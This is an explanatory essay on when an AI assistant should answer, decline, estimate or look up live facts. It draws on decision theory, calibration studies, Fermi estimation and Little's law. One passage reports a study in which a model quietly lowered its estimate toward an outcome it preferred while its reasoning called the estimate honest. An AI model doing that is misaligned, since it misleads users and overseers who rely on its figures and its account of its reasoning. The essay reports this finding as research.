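Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. The penalty c expresses how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the chance of being right is p, then:

expected value of answering = p − c(1 − p)

This equals p(1 + c) − c, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 3 it needs a 75% chance of being right, and with c = 9 it needs 90%. If there is no penalty for mistakes (c = 0), any guess is at least as good as declining.

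The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher who studied pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read handwritten digits. These systems can reject an input instead of guessing what it is. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow gave the best rule for rejecting inputs and described how errors and rejections trade off against each other. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for a system with a penalty of 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one and d for rejecting. The system should reject when its most likely label has a probability of 1 − d or less. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the example is d = 0.2, so the system answers only above 80%, and probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

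Chow's threshold is the same as c/(1 + c). Declining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + c points less, so the loss from declining is 1/(1 + c) of the loss from a wrong answer. A ratio of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a penalty of c = 4.

Suppose a model is asked who the British prime minister is, and there is a 0.74 chance that the last one it knows of is still in office, a rough figure based on how often Britain has changed prime ministers lately. For a pub quiz, c might be 1, so giving the name is worth 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 points. For a formal letter, c might be 3, so giving the name is worth 0.74 − 3 × 0.26 = −0.04 points, and declining is slightly better. If the chance were 0.76 instead, giving the name in the letter would be slightly better.

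If a search gives the right name 97% of the time and takes time and money worth 0.05 points, then at c = 3 it is worth 0.97 − 3 × 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.83. The table shows how the result varies with the penalty and with the time and money spent searching. Declining is always worth 0.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer from memory | Search costing 0.05 | Search costing 0.50 | Search costing 0.90 |
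|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.83 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 9 | −1.60 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 40 | −9.66 | −0.28 | −0.73 | −1.13 |

When the deduction for searching is small, searching is the best choice until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 31, at which point even a 3% chance of error is too great a risk. When the deduction is 0.50, answering from memory is slightly better than searching for the pub quiz, but searching is better for the letter. When it is 0.90, the assistant should never search. It should answer from memory when the stakes are low and decline when they are high.

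Giving every refusal a score of 0 is a simplification. "I don't know, but the government's website lists the prime minister" is worth more than "I don't know", because the user can look there. If we deduct 0.20 points because the user has to check, and checking gives the right answer 97% of the time, that reply is worth 0.68 at c = 3.

All of this depends on a good estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. If an assistant estimates its chance of being right at 90% when it is really 60%, then at c = 3 its calculated gain is 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses 0.6 on average.

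In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, called a selector, to estimate whether each answer from the open model Qwen3-14B was right, and released only answers that scored above a chosen threshold. On one set of trivia questions, the selector released more answers than filtering by the model's own confidence would have, and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% rather than 23.0%). On a second set, it still beat filtering by the model's own confidence but scored worse than declining every question would have. The researchers had calibrated it only on the first set, which probably explains much of the difference.

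### What a search costs and what it adds

When the alternative is to answer from memory, a search that is right with probability q pays off if:

(q − p)(1 + c) > cost of the search

Higher stakes therefore favor searching, but only if the search is more reliable than memory. A model that is 99% sure who discovered penicillin would do worse relying on a search that is right 97% of the time, even if searching took no time or money.

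In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe people and things mentioned in real chats, first without a web search, then with a required search, and then with the choice left to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose for itself. If it had searched only when that improved the answer, it would have scored 0.94 and searched on 39% of the requests. No assistant could fully reach that score, because doing so requires knowing in advance how each search will turn out.

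The models did not always ignore poor search results, although in theory extra information can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, searching made 32% of the already good answers worse and improved 44% of the others. Many of these requests concerned facts that rarely change, so the results are more relevant to needless searches for such facts than to looking up who is prime minister.

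Looking up the answer to a single question costs little. Wu and colleagues' figures imply a cost of a few cents per search at most in the run where GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to search. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) points out that these costs add up when an agent makes dozens of such decisions in a session. Searching also makes the user wait, which matters more in a spoken conversation than in a written report.

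In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested search decisions under a scoring rule that made a right answer after a search only 10% to 65% as valuable as an immediate one, with no penalty for mistakes. Always searching raised a small model's accuracy from 23% to 58%, but lowered its average score from 0.226 to 0.213. When the model decided case by case whether to search, using a calibrated estimate of its chance of being right, it scored 0.293. Few chat users would lose as much from a short delay as this test assumed. By the paper's rule, it is worth looking up who the prime minister is if the delay removes less than about a quarter of the answer's value.

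Low confidence is a reason to look something up when searching is easy, and it can be a reason to decline when no search is available. In *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained a model with a penalty for each search, then removed the search tool and counted every attempted search as a refusal. The model distinguished the questions it could answer from those it couldn't about as well as a model trained specifically to decline.

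### What an estimate is worth to the user

The scoring so far treats every answer as right or wrong, which suits a name but not an estimate. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes a spectrum between answering and refusing, with replies in the middle such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." How good such a reply is depends on what the user will do with it.

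The value of information is how much a person can expect a decision to improve if they learn something before making it. Suppose a user with £100 in cash asks what a taxi will cost, to decide whether to stop at a cash machine. Stopping takes 10 minutes, and arriving without enough money would waste an hour. Before asking, the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the fare is over £100, so skipping the machine would waste 18 minutes on average and it is better to stop. A user who knew the exact fare would stop only when necessary, which would take 3 minutes on average. The value of knowing the fare is therefore the 7 minutes it saves, on average, compared with always stopping.

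The assistant doesn't know the exact fare, but it can give a 90% interval of £35 to £70. Even if the other 10% of the probability all lay above £100, skipping the machine would lose the user only 6 minutes on average, so they can go straight to the taxi. If the assistant had refused to estimate, the user would have gone to the machine. Learning that the fare is £52 would help very little, because every fare in the range leads to the same choice.

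A range can be more useful than a refusal even when the assistant has no grounds for an exact figure. Under right-or-wrong scoring, an exact fare such as "£52" would probably be marked wrong, and the assistant would do better to decline. A range is much less useful to a user who has only £50 and needs a quote from the taxi firm.

Researchers have begun to apply this idea to AI agents, mostly to decide when an agent should question its user. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan, and includes control facts that wouldn't change it, which a good agent doesn't ask about. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. They criticize fixed confidence thresholds because these need separate tuning for each task and ignore differences in stakes. Across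 four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method matched or beat the best thresholds they could set by hand.

If a street has two pharmacies and both close at six, an assistant that knows it is nine in the evening has no reason to ask which one the user means, because both are closed. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly warns that trivial questions waste the user's time and suggests stating an assumption that the user can correct. For example, an assistant asked about popular colleges in Rochester should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another Rochester.

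### The case for refusing more often

One argument for declining is that people tend to make their ranges too narrow, and an assistant that learns from human writing may do the same. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people to answer 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer. The ranges contained it only 43% of the time. The typical participant would have had to make their ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%.

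This is a good reason to distrust a stated "95%", but not to discard the range. In the same study, people gave wider ranges when their errors were larger, with a correlation of 0.76, so a listener could still use the width to judge how large the error might be. An assistant's developer can also measure how often its ranges miss the true value and widen them.

Some honest ranges, however, are too wide to be useful. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern give the example of putting the population of the United Kingdom between 1 million and 1 billion. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who know little about a subject often give a more precise answer than their confidence supports, because a vague one would be uninformative. When the experimenters allowed "don't know", people could say that instead of choosing between an overly precise answer and an uninformative one.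 An assistant also needs to be able to say it doesn't know when no range is both believable and useful.

The choice also depends on whether the person can check the answer. Someone who asks for the time while holding a phone will notice a mistake, but someone who asks by voice whether a distant pharmacy is open may set off because of the reply. A wrong answer would do the second person more harm, so the assistant needs to be more confident before giving a plain "yes". But a refusal would also do them more harm, since they have fewer other ways to find out.

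The third argument is that a model with an outdated memory gives the same wrong name to everyone who asks who the prime minister is, whereas a person who misremembers misleads only a few friends. Suppose a million people ask, with p = 0.74 and c = 3. If the errors were independent, the total would be close to −40,000 points. But the answers are all right or all wrong together, so the total is either a gain of 1 million points or a loss of 3 million. The expected total is the same in both cases, so scale alone doesn't change which response is best for each user. Scale does matter if harm grows faster than the number of people misled, for instance if they publish the wrong name and other people then rely on it. However, a developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it added the American president's name to Claude's system prompt.

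### The case for estimating more often

The main argument for estimating is that a bare refusal gives the user no information about the answer. The taxi passenger still has to stop at the cash machine, and someone who wonders whether 500 or 50,000 aircraft are in the air still doesn't know. A refusal does warn the user that they need another source, which is useful if they would otherwise have trusted a bad guess. But an estimate can include the same warning, so this is a reason to refuse only when the estimate would add little or the user is likely to overlook the warning.

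People also seem to want an informed guess. In an experiment from *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Although the researchers told them the true number was 159, 90% preferred the narrow range that missed it.

That result supports estimating, but only weakly supports giving a narrow range, because the participants already knew the answer and had nothing to decide. Someone who ordered 150 flags based on the first range would have been nine short, while someone given the second range would have looked up the number. Yaniv and Foster also note that a listener can judge at once how informative an estimate is, but often learns only later whether it was accurate. Users who rate a chatbot's reply as soon as they read it are in the same position,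 so their ratings probably favor more precision than is good for them.

The objections apply mainly to exact figures and to names given without a date. They are much weaker against a range that has a good record of containing the truth. An assistant that can't look up a quantity, such as a taxi fare or an aircraft count, should usually estimate it. Names and yes-or-no questions don't allow a range, so the choice should depend more on the stakes.

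### Whether a ranking without numbers is enough

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one, with not answering in the middle, but does not score them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains why a ranking alone can't settle most choices under risk. In its example, one option gives an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. The first option has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second option the higher average, 5 against 3.

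The same thing happens with the prime minister. Each row of the table below gives scores that fit OpenAI's ranking and the expected value of answering from memory when that answer has a 0.74 chance of being right.

| Scores, from confident right to confident wrong | Confident answer | Hedged answer | No answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0, −1, −2 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 | Hedge |
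| 1, 0.8, 0, −3, −6 | −0.82 | −0.19 | 0 | Decline |
| 1, 0.3, 0, −1, −1.1 | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0 | Answer confidently |

The ranking is compatible with all three responses, so two people could follow it and train assistants that behave in opposite ways. OpenAI separately advises taking more care when a mistake could do serious harm. This suggests the second row for high-stakes questions, but OpenAI doesn't specify how high the stakes must be.

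A ranking of outcomes from best to worst is enough to choose a response if, for each outcome, that response is at least as likely as the alternatives to lead to that outcome or a better one. For example, a confident answer that is right 97% of the time beats one that is right 74% of the time, however much better a right answer is than a wrong one. The ranking therefore supports searching before answering, as long as searching has no drawbacks. If it does, the choice again depends on how much better some outcomes are than others, which the ranking doesn't show.

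The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard way to get those numbers by asking people about gambles. A developer could ask users what chance a name must have of being right for them to prefer it to no answer. If a user says 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and at 90% it is 9. The answers would differ between users and between a quiz and a formal letter. Gambles also can't show whether one person's loss matters more than another's, so a developer who sets a single threshold for everyone has to make that judgment separately.

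## How can a present fact be estimated without observing it?

To choose between answering, declining and searching, an assistant needs to estimate the chance that a remembered name is still right, or a range for a quantity. It can work out either one from old information if it knows roughly how that kind of fact changes, and different patterns of change need different calculations. The holder of an office stays the same for years and then changes in a day. A price changes often, but usually by a little. The number of aircraft in the air depends on how many take off and how long they stay up, and whether a pharmacy is open depends on the hour and the day.

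### Facts that switch

Suppose that an office changes hands every five years on average, and that an assistant's information about it is 1.5 years old. If a change is equally likely in every month, the chance of one in any given month is about 1 in 60. The chance of getting through 18 months without one is (59/60)^18, or about 0.74. Using ever shorter steps leads to a general formula, in which exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x:

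chance of no change = exp(−time elapsed ÷ average time between changes)

For this office the formula gives exp(−1.5/5) = exp(−0.3), which is again about 0.74.

The result depends heavily on the average. Britain had six changes of prime minister in about ten years up to July 2026, or one every 20 months. At that rate, the chance that the last known prime minister is still in office falls to 0.74 after six months and to 0.41 after 18.

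An assistant that doesn't know today's date can apply the formula to the earlier estimate of 11 months since its cutoff, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. For an office that changes every five years, the chance of no change is about 0.83, ranging from 0.92 at 5 months to 0.75 at 17 months.

When an election date is known, the estimate should use it instead of the average. There have been 47 American presidencies since 1789, or about one every five years, so the formula gives 0.74 for any gap of 18 months. But a new president normally takes office on a fixed date, January 20 of the year after an election. Suppose a model's information ends in January 2026 and someone asks it in July 2027 who the president is. No inauguration is scheduled between those dates, so only death, resignation or removal could have changed the answer. Eight presidents have died in office and one has resigned.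 That is about one early departure every 26 years, so the chance of no change is about 0.94.

If the assistant's information ends in January 2028 and the question comes in July 2029, the chance that Donald Trump is still president is almost zero, because an inauguration falls in between and the Constitution doesn't allow him another term. For a president who could run again and had a 60% chance of winning, the chance of still being in office would be 0.94 × 0.6, or about 0.56.

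Election dates help less in Britain, where the governing party can replace a prime minister at any time. Only one of the six recent changes of prime minister, Keir Starmer's arrival in July 2024, followed a general election. News from just before the training cutoff is more useful in Britain. A model whose training data included reports of Starmer's resignation and Andy Burnham's likely succession should name Burnham as the probable prime minister, whatever probability the formula gives for Starmer.

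The formula also fails when changes come in clusters. Three people served as British prime minister within eight weeks in the autumn of 2022. A model whose training data ended during such a period should assume a much faster rate of change than the long-run average.

### Quantities that drift

For a price or a population, the best starting point is usually the last known value. The range around it should widen as time passes:

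90% interval = last value × exp(±1.645 × yearly variation × √years elapsed)

The yearly variation is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than this. The 1.645 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The square root is there because rises and falls partly cancel out, so a quantity typically moves only twice as far in four years as in one.

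If the last known value is 100, the yearly variation is 20% and 1.5 years have passed, the exponent is 1.645 × 0.20 × 1.22, or about 0.40, and exp(0.40) is about 1.5. The interval runs from 100 ÷ 1.5 to 100 × 1.5, or about 67 to 150. It extends further above 100 than below because the method measures change as a proportion, so a fall to two-thirds counts as the same size as a rise by half. With a yearly variation of 1%, which might suit a large city's population, the interval would be 98 to 102.

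The assistant should count the time elapsed since the date of the figure, which may be well before its training cutoff. A model with a 2026 cutoff might have learned a population figure from a 2022 census. If the quantity has a clear trend, the assistant should also shift the middle of the range to match. Growth of 5% a year would raise the central value in the example from 100 to about 108 and shift the interval to about 72 to 161.

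*Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to improve on the last known value. It gave nine models a past figure for each of 15 quantities, such as Ford's quarterly sales, and asked for the figure a year later, which came out after the models' cutoffs. Each model's estimate was the median of 30 sampled answers. Seven of the nine models were off by 8% to 10% on average. Repeating the earlier figure would have given an average error of 8.5%, so the models' reasoning about trends added almost nothing. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and 15 questions are too few to detect small differences in accuracy.

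The other two models were off by more than 50%. One of them answered "0" in nine of its 30 attempts at Tesla's revenue, because it treated the question as too speculative and the prompt required a number. An assistant that has to give a figure should fall back on the last known one.

The typical yearly change in this set was about 12%. That variation gives an interval of 82% to 122% of each quantity's earlier figure, which contains the later figure for 13 of the 15 quantities. The two exceptions were sales of the PlayStation 5, which fell by 27%, and the number of satellites launched by the United States, which rose by 31%. Past variation is a poor guide when a trend changes like this, so estimates for a product late in its life or an industry in a boom need a wider range.

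### Counts in a steady flow

Almost none of the aircraft in the air now were there this time yesterday. Their number still stays fairly stable, because it depends on only two things:

average number present = arrivals per unit of time × average time each one stays

This is Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little. In MathWorld's example, a college that admits 6,000 students a year and keeps each for two years on average has 12,000 students. The law also gives the average stay when the total and the arrival rate are known. Little and Graves, in *Little's Law* (2008), describe a wine cellar that holds about 160 bottles and whose owner buys about eight a month, so each bottle stays for 20 months on average.

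An assistant can estimate how many aircraft are in the air from the number of flights per day and their average length. If 100,000 flights a day last an average of 2.5 hours, they total 250,000 hours of flying. Dividing that by 24 hours gives an average of about 10,400 aircraft in the air. The flights can differ in length without changing this result, as long as the 2.5-hour average is correct.

The law holds for averages over a long period in which the system neither fills up nor empties. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* uses a supermarket to show that the law is also exact over a limited period that starts and ends with the system empty. The sky is never empty, but the flights that cross midnight make little difference over a year.

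Both inputs for the aircraft estimate hold up reasonably well. Ova's *How Many Planes Fly a Day?* cites figures from OAG, an aviation data company, that average 101,941 scheduled flights a day over most of 2024. The average flight time of 2.5 hours has weaker support. REVA's *Airplane Flights Statistics in the U.S. for 2026* (2026) gives about 44,360 flights a day in American airspace and about 5,000 aircraft in the air at a time. By Little's law, the average flight lasts about 2.7 hours, though the 5,000 is clearly rounded. With these figures, the estimate rises from 10,400 to about 11,500.

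**Combining the errors.** Suppose that each input could be wrong by a factor of 1.3 either way, as a 90% interval. If both were too low by that much, the result would be too low by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69. But independent errors seldom both reach their limits in the same direction. On a log scale, multiplication becomes addition, and the spreads of independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

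combined log error = √((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.3)²) = √(0.262² + 0.262²) ≈ 0.371

Since exp(0.371) is about 1.45, the 90% interval runs from 10,400 ÷ 1.45 to 10,400 × 1.45, or about 7,200 to 15,100.

If the two errors always went the same way, the interval would be 6,200 to 17,600. This could happen if the model's figures predated a boom in long-distance travel, making both the flight count and the average duration too low. The errors can also offset each other. A source that leaves out short regional flights gives a flight count that is too low and an average duration that is too high.

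**Choosing matching inputs.** A larger danger is multiplying two numbers that describe different things. Air Dolomiti's *How Many Aeroplanes Head for the Skies Each Day Around the World?* gives two flight counts. The first, 230,409, is Flightradar24's count for one day in July. It is far above Flightradar24's commercial record, so it must include gliders and other aircraft whose flights are mostly shorter than an airliner's. The second, 15 million take-offs a year or 41,000 a day, is close to REVA's figure for the United States alone, so it is unlikely to be a world total. The table shows the estimates an assistant gets by combining various counts with an airliner's flight time.

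| Flights per day | Hours per flight | Average number in the air | What the flight count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 2.5 | 4,300 | Probably one country |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 10,400 | Commercial flights, round figure |
| 101,941 | 2.7 | 11,500 | Scheduled flights in 2024 |
| 153,359 | 2.5 | 16,000 | Commercial flights on the record day in July 2026 |
| 230,409 | 2.5 | 24,000 | All kinds of aircraft on a July day |

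The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, even though the arithmetic in every row is correct. The interval of 7,200 to 15,100 allows for errors in the value of each input but not for choosing the wrong input.

As a separate check, live trackers show 10,000 to 15,000 aircraft for most of a normal day, according to de Vries. The estimate of 10,400 is therefore plausible but towards the low end, perhaps because trackers also show aircraft other than scheduled airliners.

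Figures from before a shock can stay wrong for years. NZ Herald reported that, according to a spokeswoman for the tracking company FlightAware, the pandemic had cut the average number of commercial aircraft in the air by 10% to 20% from its 2017 level, to between about 7,800 and 8,750. An assistant also can't safely adjust an old figure using news about something related. PAX News' *Global commercial flights hit single-day record despite softer demand* (2026) reports that flights set a single-day record in July, only weeks after an airline association reported a 2.2% fall in passenger demand. An assistant that had read only the passenger report might have lowered its estimate of flights just before the record.

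### Facts with a daily or yearly rhythm

Little's law gives an average for the whole day, but someone who asks how many aircraft are in the air wants the current number. Flightradar24 puts the count between 8,000 and 20,000, according to *Here's How Many Planes Are in the Sky Right Now*. The count tends to be highest in summer between 2 and 4 p.m. Western European Time, when it is morning in North America and afternoon in Europe.

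An assistant that knows the time can correct for this. On July 6, 2023, Flightradar24 tracked 134,386 commercial flights. If each lasted 2.5 hours, an average of 14,000 were in the air at once. The next day, according to PAX News, Flightradar24 reported more than 20,000 in the air at one moment, about 1.4 times that average. For a summer afternoon in Europe, the assistant could multiply its estimate of the day's average by roughly 1.4. The true multiplier may be a little lower, since the 20,000 may include aircraft that weren't on commercial flights.

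For a yes-or-no question, the equivalent is a base rate, the share of similar cases in which the answer is yes. Suppose a typical pharmacy is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. on Saturdays. It is open for 49 of the 168 hours in a week, so an assistant that doesn't know the day or the time can only put the chance that it is open at 29%.

Now suppose the assistant knows that it is 3 p.m. on a weekday, when 95% of pharmacies are open, or 20% on a public holiday. England has eight public holidays in a normal year, which is about 3% of weekdays. The chance that the pharmacy is open is 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.20, or about 93%. If the assistant also knows the date and can rule out a holiday, the chance is 95%. Most of the improvement comes from knowing the day and the time, so a timestamp in the context helps more here than a newer training cutoff.

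A question can itself be evidence about its answer. Someone who asks at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday whether a pharmacy is open may be standing in front of a locked door, so the share of all pharmacies open at that hour is too high an estimate of the chance that this one is open.

Weather follows the seasons, so the assistant should start from the usual value for the time of year, even if it has a more recent figure from another season. In one question, Chuang and colleagues gave New Jersey's average temperature for June 2023, 67.8°F, and asked for the June 2024 figure, which was 73.6°F. The average of many past Junes would normally be a safer basis for an estimate than a single June. Unlike a share price, the temperature tends to return to its usual level, so the range of likely values for next June is hardly wider than the range for this June. Base rates fail when something interrupts the usual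 pattern, such as a storm, a strike or a staff illness, and they become outdated if the pattern itself changes, for instance when a chain of shops shortens its hours.

### How accurate models' estimates are

Researchers have mostly tested models on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that are impractical to measure. The first large collection came from Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*. They gathered 928 real problems from quizzes, science competitions and websites (a set called realFP) and generated another 10,000 from 12 templates, such as how many of one object fit inside another. Their score gives full marks for an exact answer and deducts a third for each factor of ten by which the answer is off:

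score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(estimate ÷ reference answer)|)

An answer ten times too high scores 0.67, and one 1,000 times too high scores 0. Google's T5, a language model that the researchers trained further on example problems, scored 0.21 at best on the real problems, slightly below the 0.22 it would have scored by answering 1,000 to every question.

An estimate can score well even when the reasoning behind it is bad. On a problem about how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, T5 multiplied 10,000 people by "10 stations in Europe" to get 100,000, and scored 0.98 because the reference answer was 85,090. The reference answer is doubtful too. It multiplies 1.27 million people in the air worldwide by 6.7%, Europe's share of the Earth's land. Europe's share of air traffic is much larger than that, so the true number is probably higher.

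Later models did better on the same problems, but not well. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 556 of them and found scores between 0.40 and 0.50, where an answer about 30 times too high or too low scores 0.5. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), 15 open models came within a factor of about three of the reference answer on only 12% to 34% of problems, and were off by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the leading models of 2026 estimate.

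Ordinary statistics are a better comparison for most live-state questions, since a taxi fare is more like an average salary than the number of golf balls that would raise the oceans over the land. For *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) calculated 178 averages and percentages from data on jobs, company funding and American health. They narrowed the groups being measured with up to three randomly chosen conditions, as in the average weight of adults who have diabetes and take medication for depression, so that most of the answers were unlikely to appear in the training data.

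The study then compared the models' estimates with averages from a few randomly chosen people, jobs or companies. Most models' average errors were no smaller than those from averaging five such examples. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer than the five-example average on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the funding questions and 37% of the job questions. Combining its estimate with the five examples was more accurate than using the examples alone about 70% of the time in all three areas. A rough estimate from memory can therefore be useful even when an assistant has a little fresh data, such as two recent taxi receipts.

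Newer models were more accurate on similar questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, including rates of illness, personality scores and salaries. The median error was about 23% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% to 21% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The lower Gemini figure understates its error, because at that setting the model gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions, and those it answered tended to be easier. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the error ranged from 71% at the lowest reasoning effort to 37% at the highest, and the smallest models were off by 78% or more at most settings.

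Models were weaker on American health data. Their median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. They did well on rare conditions but badly on common ones. An assistant with a similar bias would underestimate how often ordinary things happen, so a developer who relies on its base rates should check them against real data.

Models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), the best model's 90% intervals contained the true value 79.1% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so 65% of the time on average.

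### Working from factors or guessing directly

Splitting a question into factors helps only if the model has good estimates of the factors. Kalyan and colleagues had T5 answer each problem both directly and by writing a short program that broke it into smaller questions and combined the results. When the researchers supplied the necessary facts, the programs scored 0.36, compared with 0.18 for the direct answers. When T5 had to provide the facts itself, the programs scored 0.04 and the direct answers 0.21.

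Fortuna and Bertalanič found something similar five years later. They had models list the factors for each problem and used software to multiply them, which ruled out arithmetic mistakes. The share of answers off by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, because the models chose the wrong factors and multiplying several of them produced larger errors than a single guess. Giving each model a template for breaking down the problem, without the calculator, reduced the average error by 4.6%, but the researchers tried so many variations that this could have been due to chance.

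Splitting an estimate into factors is worthwhile when their combined uncertainty is smaller than that of a direct guess. If a calculation multiplies k factors, and each could independently be wrong by a factor of f, the result could be wrong by a factor of f^√k. Two factors with an uncertainty of 1.3 each have a combined uncertainty of 1.45, as in the aircraft example. Five factors with an uncertainty of 3 each have a combined uncertainty of almost 12, so a direct guess reliable to within a factor of 5 would be better.

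By the same rule, a model that remembers the range shown by flight trackers should use it. The range of 10,000 to 15,000 is about 12,200 to within a factor of 1.22 either way, which is narrower than the result from Little's law. The Little's law calculation is still a useful check, because it would show if the model had mistaken a whole day's flights for the number in the air.

Longer reasoning does not replace knowing the inputs. In Hobor and colleagues' test, more reasoning effort did not consistently help across models. It clearly helped GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 4.5's error stayed at about 23%.

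Asking the same model repeatedly helps only if its answers vary a lot. When Chuang and colleagues asked how many marbles fill a measuring cup, one model gave 30 different answers between 0 and 73,384. Taking the median removed some absurd guesses and gave 81, close to the true number of 62. The models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested were more consistent. About 91% of the variance in their errors came from mistakes that a model repeated every time it answered the same question, so averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. For example, a model that has learned an outdated flight count will use it in all 30 calculations.

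A model that builds an estimate from factors can also change those factors to adjust the result. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was no higher than 40 million, and to a bad one otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 started with 450 spots per giraffe, which made 54 million in total. It then tried 400, 350 and finally 300, and answered 36 million. A summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

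Most of the models in that study shifted their estimates towards the good cause to some degree. Users rarely attach a charity bet to a question about the time or a taxi fare, but they may make it obvious which answer they hope for, such as a fare below the £50 they have with them. An assistant can reduce the risk of drifting towards that answer by choosing a value for each factor before multiplying them, and by changing a value afterwards only if it finds a specific mistake.

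## When should the assistant use a tool or send the user to one?

A lookup usually beats an estimate from memory. If the assistant can't look something up, the user often can. Search routing is the decision, by the model or the software around it, whether to look something up before answering. Companies don't publish how their routing works, and it probably changes all the time, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in a journalism magazine. The steps that any such system has to get right are still fairly clear:

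| Step | When the question is who the UK prime minister is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize that the answer may have changed | The office changes hands often, and the model's information is months old. | The model treats its memory as current. |
| Check which tools exist | Web search is on. | The model overlooks a tool, or the user has switched search off. |
| Call one | Search for the current prime minister. | The query misses the point, or the tool returns an error. |
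| Judge the result's age and source | Prefer the government's own page to an article from June. | An old or unreliable page passes for a current one. |
| Answer with a date | "Andy Burnham, who took office on July 20, 2026." | The answer leaves out the date, or the model ignores the result and answers from memory. |

A failure in any of the five steps is enough to spoil the answer. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five work only 77% of the time.

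### How much search results help

The clearest early evidence that search helps comes from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), published when few chatbots could search. *FreshLLMs* introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. Some have answers that never change, some have answers that change over several years or within one, and some rest on a false premise. On the 500 test questions, GPT-4 alone scored 28.6% under strict marking, which gave no credit for an answer containing any false or outdated statement. With ten pieces of evidence from Google in its prompt, it scored 75.6%. On questions whose answers change within a year, its score rose from 12.0% to 59.2%.

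GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one piece of evidence and 77.6% with 15. Putting the newest evidence last, closest to the question, raised the score by about two percentage points compared with a random order. The score on facts that never change also rose, from 64.3% to 94.4%, so part of the overall gain was unrelated to recent events.

Vu and colleagues ran a search for every question, so their experiment tested how well a model uses search results but not whether it searches at the right times. They also excluded questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, such as how many aircraft are in the air.

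Search still makes a large difference to newer products. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared chatbots with and without web search over 14 days of questions about American and Canadian news. The chatbots answered 89% to 97% of the questions correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. Each question had five options, so random guessing would have scored about 20%.

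### The Maduro case

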